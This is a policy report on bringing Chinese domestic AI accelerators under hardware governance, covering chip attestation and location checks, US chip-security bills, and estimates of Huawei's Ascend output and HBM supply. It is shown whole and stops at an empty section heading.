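# Bringing the Domestic AI Chips of China and Other Rival States Under Hardware Governance

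## Hardware governance and the chips it does not reach

Hardware governance regulates artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run AI models. A government or treaty body would count those chips, locate them, or limit what their owners can do with them, in some versions through functions built into the chips. The approach depends on how few companies make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that goes with them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits.

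That description fits the chips of Nvidia and AMD but poorly fits the accelerators that Huawei and other Chinese firms design and that Chinese factories now make. Nearly all proposals for building controls into AI chips are designed for the Western products.

### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Huawei calls its Ascend products neural processing units (NPUs). An accelerator is sold as a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic die, cut from a wafer in a factory called a fab, does the arithmetic, and large accelerators often have two or more logic dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The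 package wires these pieces together, and assembling it is also a difficult manufacturing step.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its power, memory and connections. The manufacturer can change firmware after the sale but cannot change the logic die. The package sits in a host server, whose ordinary processors load programs and send work to the accelerator. Fast links join the accelerators within a server or rack, and a slower network joins the racks. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which exchange results over these connections at every step.

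Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Ten thousand chips that are half as fast equal 5,000 H100e. The unit does not measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two fleets with the same total can differ considerably in what they can train.

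### How a chip proves what it is

A governance feature is a function built into a chip or its firmware that lets an outside party identify the chip, learn about its use, or limit its use. Much of the literature calls these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. Most of them need a hardware root of trust, a protected circuit that holds secret keys nobody can alter. Every other security claim about the chip depends on this circuit, because whoever runs the host server can make ordinary software report false information.

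The circuit is used here mainly for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware it is running. At start-up, the chip records a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, a step called measured boot. Secure boot is stricter and prevents the chip from starting firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. A verifier, which may be remote, then sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprint, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. The random number prevents a cheater from replaying an old answer.

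Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can imitate the chip from any computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as the main security problem for chips that attest to their location. The certificate is the other weak point, because the verifier has to trust the manufacturer not to keep copies of the keys or certify firmware that reports falsely. American officials can probably accept that when the manufacturer is Nvidia, but they would find it harder with Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with Nvidia.

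### The features on offer

The feature closest to being available is a unique identity for each chip. Since the H100, Nvidia has built a separate secret key into each data-centre GPU. It uses the key for "confidential computing", in which a customer checks the chip before sending it sensitive work. The customer's code then runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Governance would also require a register linking each identity to an owner and a location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations.

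One way to check a chip's location is for a server at a known place to send it a challenge and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates the method as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can also delay replies from a chip in the right country.

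Customers already use some form of location check. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

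Usage metering would record how much computing a chip has done, or what kind, and report it to an outside party. Operators already use similar counters to manage their own machines. A meter that the operator cannot falsify is still a proposal, as is a more ambitious design in which a secure processor beside the AI chip checks the chip's memory against the work its owner has declared.

Expiring licences go further, because the firmware would let the chip run at full speed only while it held a valid signed licence. Each licence would cover a set amount of time or computation, and the owner would have to apply for the next one. The owner could load it by hand, so the chip would need no network connection. Intel has sold server processors with functions that a paid licence unlocks, which shows that the basic mechanism works commercially. No company ships an AI accelerator with a licence that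 an outside authority can let lapse, and only three of the eight proposals include expiring licences.

Nvidia's A800 and H800 are a partial precedent for limiting the links between chips. Nvidia made them for China after the US export rules of October 2022, with slower links than the originals, until the US government restricted those models too. Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective limit, in which 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very narrow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes little bandwidth, but it could not usefully join a larger training run, because the chips in such a run exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters. For a model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes. Distributed training methods that compress these exchanges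 or make them less frequent would weaken the limit, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods as one of the core difficulties of verification.

### US chip-security law in December 2026

No American statute yet requires a governance feature in an AI chip. The closest is a bill, the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing objected when that plan took shape in July.

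On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the attachment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed. The plan also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. As of 5 December negotiators had not released the combined text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

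The March version of the Chip Security Act requires less hardware than its name implies. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware and hardware, but also "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department could therefore meet the first requirement, due one year after enactment, with physical inventories alone. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due after two years, and the department would then have up to two more years to require them, though it would not have to. If the bill became law this month on those terms, a compulsory feature built into the chip might not arrive until the end of 2030.

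Industry has questioned whether the tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

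*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, falls between the two positions. It argues that timing-based checks backed by physical inspections would be affordable and give investigators leads, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Where American authority stops

US export law continues to apply to goods and technology after they cross borders. It covers Nvidia and AMD because they are American companies, and TSMC, which makes their chips in Taiwan, because it relies on American equipment and software. A rule requiring every advanced chip to have a certain feature before it leaves the factory would apply to all three companies.

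On paper, the Chip Security Act also applies to Huawei. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the act covers chips by export classification, which depends largely on performance. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach US rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Such a warning can deter a data-centre operator in Malaysia, but it does not enable the US government to make Huawei redesign chips it sells in China.

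The Act's mechanisms would also not be useful on such a chip. They are meant to show whether a product "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", and an Ascend made in Shanghai and installed in Guizhou has not been diverted.

Chinese chip companies also have little incentive to adopt the mechanisms. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) present easier and larger shipments to foreign partners as a benefit of building them into chips, but Huawei has no such shipments to gain. Washington has also already used most of the penalties it could have threatened. Between 2019 and 2023 it put Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and the chipmaker SMIC on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling them American technology without a licence.

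Ten Chinese designers appear in the rest of this account.

| Designer | Accelerators | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei HiSilicon | Ascend | Huawei's chip-design arm |
| Alibaba T-Head | Hanguang, Zhenwu | Alibaba's chip-design arm |
| Cambricon | MLU (Siyuan) | Grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Hygon | DCU | Also makes server processors from a design licensed by AMD |
| Biren | BR series | Start-up founded in 2019 |
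| Moore Threads | MTT series | Founded by a former head of Nvidia's China business |
| MetaX | Xiyun C series | Founded by former AMD engineers |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Tiangai, Zhikai | Start-up making general-purpose GPUs |
| Enflame | Suiyuan | Start-up with Tencent as a major shareholder |
| Kunlunxin | Kunlun | Began as Baidu's chip unit |

SMIC, based in Shanghai, is the main domestic maker of logic dies for China's AI chip designers. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China looks to CXMT, its largest producer of ordinary working memory, and to XMC, a Wuhan manufacturer with ties to the flash-memory firm YMTC. Several of the designers previously had their chips made by TSMC or by Samsung in South Korea, where an American rule on chip features could have applied. Such a rule could not reach the orders that move to SMIC. The MATCH Act would affect SMIC through the machines it buys, which would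 change how many chips it can make but not what functions they contain.

### What a regime might be for

How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of hardware governance. Congress is concerned with export controls, for which the regulator wants to know whether American chips have been smuggled out of the places their licences allow. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* connects the interest in location checks to the very limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls. Chips made in China are outside that task, although they may weaken the controls by giving Chinese developers an alternative.

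Domestic regulation is aimed instead at a company that trains a powerful model at home without telling the authorities or against their orders. A government has courts and inspectors to use against such a company, and it can impose conditions on any data centre within its borders, whatever make of chip it uses. For Huawei's Ascend chips, the relevant government is China's, the only one that can instruct Huawei to add a feature.

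Mutual restraint between states is the hardest case. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their study as an answer to how the United States and China would each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI development. A state that wanted to cheat would have laboratories that can open a chip and look for its keys, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against such an opponent. They expect inspectors to make up for much of this weakness by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

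They also observe that export controls make verification easier by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Since they wrote, the controls have given Chinese firms a strong reason to make their own accelerators. An agreement with Beijing that covered only Nvidia and AMD chips would leave China free to train AI models on any other chips.

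## How much computing power China's own AI chips supply

Chinese designers will add roughly 1.1 million H100e of computing power in 2026, a little under 5% of what Nvidia alone will add. The total is based on a model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e this year and assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production.

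The absolute amount is large even though the share is small. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the largest data centre operating at the end of 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200s. An H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has faster memory, so on paper Huawei's output for 2026 would have three times the computing power of Colossus.

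Huawei gives few figures. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many chips, to over 370 customers. He did not say how many chips each one contains, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Outside analysts therefore estimate the number of chips from the parts used to make them.

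### From wafer to finished chip

Some of the logic dies on every wafer have defects, and the share that works is the yield. Packaging the good dies with stacks of HBM ruins some more. The supply of good dies or of HBM, whichever is scarcer, limits how many chips can be made.

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If Huawei had one million good dies and three million stacks, it would have enough logic for 500,000 packages but enough memory for only 375,000. If one package in five then failed in assembly, Huawei could sell 300,000 chips.

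Logic dies were the scarce part at first. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes Ascend dies on a 7-nanometre-class process, a generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Large dies are especially hard to make on such a process because they are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same arithmetic, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimetres each, and about 35% for dies of 400 square millimetres.

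This is probably why Huawei chose the smaller size for the Ascend 950, its new chip for 2026. The 950's rated speed is more than a third lower than the 910C's.

While SMIC was struggling, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from Taiwan's TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through a company called Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so the leading Chinese accelerator of 2025 consisted largely of foreign components. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

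They also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then. Their conservative estimate was 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for more than a million Ascend dies. SMIC has been using most of its advanced capacity for phone chips, which are smaller and make better business sense when yields are low, so it could switch wafers to AI chips if it had a reason to.

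Production is slow, however. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into packaged Ascend chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that rate, an Ascend wafer started this month would yield finished chips around August 2027.

### Why memory limits production in 2026

HBM is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies on a base die that routes signals in and out. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that HBM's performance depends on both kinds of die and on the packaging that joins them. Chinese manufacturers face separate difficulties with each of the three.

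For two years Huawei avoided most of those difficulties by using imported HBM stacks. The US government announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. In 2025 HBM became the bottleneck because SMIC could make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

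Epoch AI calculates that Huawei had 45 million gigabytes of the memory stockpile left for 2026. The full stockpile of 13 million stacks, at 16 gigabytes each, held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, or 166 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Those chips used about 122 million gigabytes, including the fifth of the memory lost in packaging. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same rate of loss, and in Epoch AI's model it runs out in 2026.

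China's own HBM production is starting from very little. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In their model, only 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is about 25%.

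CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory currently earns higher margins than HBM, and a wafer yields more than three times as many bits of it. CXMT's share listing prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless assume that the government will push the company towards HBM, so the accuracy of their 2028 forecast depends partly on Chinese industrial policy.

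The most recent reports suggest that progress is slow. In late October, CXMT was planning to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. HBM3E is the generation that earns most of the industry's HBM revenue. CXMT's yields were 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In testing, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

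Chinese chipmakers have paid several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, and Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their own prices by 20% to 50%. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it.

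Huawei's main response has been to sell a chip without conventional HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Huawei says it designed both memories, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT already makes in quantity.

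The 950PR is for prefill, the stage of running a language model in which the chip processes all the words of a user's prompt together. Its slower memory suits this stage because the chip does a great deal of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. In the next stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time and has to read the model's parameters from memory again at each step. TrendForce describes the 950DT as the version for decode and training, which both need fast memory.

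### Rebuilding the 2026 estimate

Epoch AI assigns each Ascend model to a source of memory and adds up the results. The figure of 750,000 units for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The 430,000 units of the 910C include the 280,000 from the stockpile. Epoch AI adds the other 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make that many more chips this year.

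Another 240,000 units are 950DTs with memory from CXMT and the smaller XMC. The last 80,000 are 950DTs with memory smuggled into China this year. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It bases them on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100e by dividing each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, or 0.505 H100e. The 910C does not support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. McGuire puts the 910C at 80% of the H200's processing power, which gives 0.8 H100e.

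| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, extended by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 884,000 |

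The result is within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for Huawei. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a combined computing power of 23 million H100e, or nearly four per chip. Huawei's output of computing power is therefore 3.8% of Nvidia's, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The 950DT row for CXMT and XMC looks doubtful after the October and November reports. If Huawei received no usable Chinese HBM this year, the total would fall to about 763,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. More importantly, about 384,000 H100e, or 43% of the table's total, depend on foreign HBM. Most of that memory came from a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally replenish.

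### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for China's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest is from the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, citing a Bloomberg report, described Huawei's plan to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025.

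| Estimate | Units in 2025 | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | no figure |
| Bloomberg, via Asia Business Daily | about 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000 on Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Some of the difference comes from what each source counts. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 includes chips with TSMC dies and about 150,000 chips other than the 910C, mostly older 910Bs. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China could make from its own dies, which would explain its lower number. Bloomberg reported up to one million Ascend dies for 2025 and 1.6 million for 2026. Reading those as finished chips would overstate production, because each 910C contains two dies.

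The remaining disagreement is about supply. Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure because SMIC could exceed it with a small part of its capacity. Huawei's supernode shipments also suggest a higher figure. Huawei had shipped 1,000 supernodes by September 2026. If each were the size of its CloudMatrix 384, they would contain 384,000 chips, not counting any sold in smaller servers. However, some supernodes may be smaller, and the shipments cover more than one year.

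The higher figures for 2025 are more plausible, but the close match between 805,000 and 800,000 only weakly confirms them, because Epoch AI takes several of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's September 2025 report gives a figure of that size as its forecast for 2026.

That forecast is far below Epoch AI's estimate for this year, mainly because Huawei got around the shortage by using slower types of memory. Patel and colleagues left these out because they considered them unsuitable for leading language models, but half of Huawei's units in 2026 now use them. The two estimates for Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects enough for 240,000.

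Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's changes much less than the unit counts do. McGuire finds that even in the high case, where Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to release faster chips sooner than it had announced. In April 2026, a slide presentation by Huawei (2026) scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September, the company split the chip into two versions, moving the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third. Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that this brings the 960DT, the training version, forward by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

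The Ascend 970 is due in late 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation up to the 970, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make manufacturing failures more likely, and a large package that fails wastes more working silicon.

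Huawei plans to get past this limit by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is using this in phone chips first and expects to bring it to Ascend with the 990 in 2030. Nvidia plans to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much finer process. Epoch AI estimates that the 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to the Nvidia B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei will remain about four years behind on individual chips.

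### Projections to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from the CXMT wafer forecasts and adjusts for yields and a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers compete for it, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

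On those assumptions, Huawei's output reaches about one million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. If the other Chinese designers got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, the national total would be about 1.5 million H100e.

The projection of one million H100e for 2028 is only slightly higher than Huawei's 880,000 for 2026, although CXMT's HBM production grows several times over in between, because only the 2026 estimate includes the stockpile, the smuggled memory and the 950PR. The comparable figure for 2026 is the 121,000 H100e in the table, so production on Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years. If Huawei keeps selling chips with slower memory, its actual output in 2028 will be higher than one million.

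Smuggled HBM could raise output much further. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei obtains ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories. Output would then rise to roughly 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI regards the case as implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price. Still, it shows how strongly Chinese production depends on foreign HBM. In trade talks, Beijing has asked Washington to allow access to it.

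Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030, based on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that Chinese factories will process two million DRAM wafers a month and devote 30% of them to HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, whose specifications the company has not published. Huawei would then make between 12 and 18 million H100e in 2030. Nvidia is projected to make nearly 100 million in 2028, so Huawei would still be far behind even if Nvidia's output did not grow between 2028 and 2030.

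As Chinese memory production grows, memory becomes less of a bottleneck for Huawei. Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei could pair each gigabyte with more logic, but that would require more wafers from SMIC, and logic could again become the bottleneck.

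Epoch AI made these projections before Huawei brought the 960 forward. The change does not increase the supply of memory, but it could raise output in 2027 if the 960 gets more computing power from each gigabyte of memory than the 950 does.

### Other Chinese designers

Far less is known about the other designers. Cambricon is the largest one with an available estimate. It hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, and McGuire puts its best chip, the Siyuan 590, at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. At that performance, 300,000 chips would equal about 77,000 H100e, or 12% of Huawei's output in McGuire's high case for 2025. Cambricon has since begun quoting prices for a successor, so this year's figure could be higher.

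Epoch AI reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production but gives no unit numbers for them. The 80% share it assigns to Huawei implies about 220,000 H100e for all the other companies combined in 2026. These companies need the same memory as Huawei and, as their orders move to China, the same SMIC wafers. Higher sales at Cambricon could therefore come partly at Huawei's expense and add less to the national total than they suggest.

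Market-share figures give a different impression, but Chinese chipmakers' share can rise quickly when Nvidia's sales in China collapse, even if Chinese factories produce few additional chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts, and Deng (2026) describes the same trend in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

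### What on-paper figures leave out

H100e measures a chip's peak speed, but real workloads run slower, by an amount that depends heavily on software. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, not the 80% its specifications imply. Using that figure would lower Huawei's 2026 total from 884,000 to about 798,000 H100e, before any similar reduction for the 950.

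Leading AI developers have used Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, for years, and it has improved because they find and report its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei acknowledged in a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that customers had raised "many issues" with Ascend. The gap may narrow, because export controls are pushing more Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips and the Ascend 950 supports a style of programming closer to Nvidia's.

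H100e counts arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so it overstates the value of some Huawei chips and understates that of others. The 950PR, which accounts for 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, has slow memory that makes it a poor choice for training or for producing answers (decode). The 950DT has about half an H100's arithmetic speed but similar memory bandwidth, so H100e understates its value for decode. Measured by bandwidth, the chips Huawei is projected to make with Chinese HBM in 2028 equal 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of Nvidia's output. That is about three times Huawei's share by arithmetic speed.

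Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips at full speed, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192. In the Atlas, data must pass through several layers of switches to reach a distant chip, and traffic from other chips can slow it down. Work that stays mostly among neighbouring chips could still run well. Huawei has not published how fast data moves between distant chips, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well a SuperPoD would handle a large training run.

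## What is gained by governing only Western-designed chips

For now, Chinese developers depend heavily on Western chip designs. Nvidia will supply about 95% of the computing power that it and Chinese chip designers together add in 2026. But if Chinese developers did most of their work on Huawei's chips, features built into Nvidia's and AMD's chips would hardly affect them. A regime limited to Western chips is therefore useful for enforcing export controls and regulating companies at home, but much less useful for holding China to an agreement.

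### Whose chips Chinese developers use

The fullest count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad, and reaches 2.8 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
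| Smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Western designs make up 1.94 million H100e of this, or 68%. This counts all the rented chips as Western, which is reasonable because Epoch AI (2026) knows of no significant Ascend sales outside China. The Western share is still 52% if every Western source is at the bottom of its range and Chinese production is at the top, and it rises to 87% if the extremes are reversed. Among the chips physically in China, Western and Chinese designs are almost equal.

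The Western share has probably fallen since then. Chinese designers are adding about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, while legal imports of Nvidia's H200 have stalled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, the two governments have made contradictory demands. Beijing has told Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while Washington requires that the chips they order stay in China.

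Smuggling has offset some of this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on 4 December that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100e. At the same ratio, the smuggled chips would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100e, three times ChinaTalk's median. If the table used that figure and this year's Chinese production, with the other rows unchanged, the Western share would be about 59%.

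Chinese makers took nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* (2026). This figure covers only one year's sales inside China and leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad.

Western chips matter most in training, which most governance proposals target. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (September 2026). WireScreen, a supply-chain data vendor, counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 and found that developers had trained only two of them on Chinese-made chips.

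### Tracing smuggled chips

Export-control officials want to know which American chips have gone missing and who diverted them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Specific allegations in indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of that.

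US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying. In a separate case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

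Location checks would help with both. If every chip had to answer a timed challenge from a known server, the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites would have stopped answering from Malaysia, and a register would show which shipments they came in. Investigators would get a lead within days of the diversion instead of waiting for a physical count. But the check would not disable the chips, a smuggler could keep them offline, and it would not cover older chips that cannot answer.

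Governing only Western-designed chips would be worthwhile even if it stopped just some of the smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025 alone. Halving that would keep 240,000 a year out of China, about twice what Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and would not require any feature in Huawei's chips.

### Chips rented abroad

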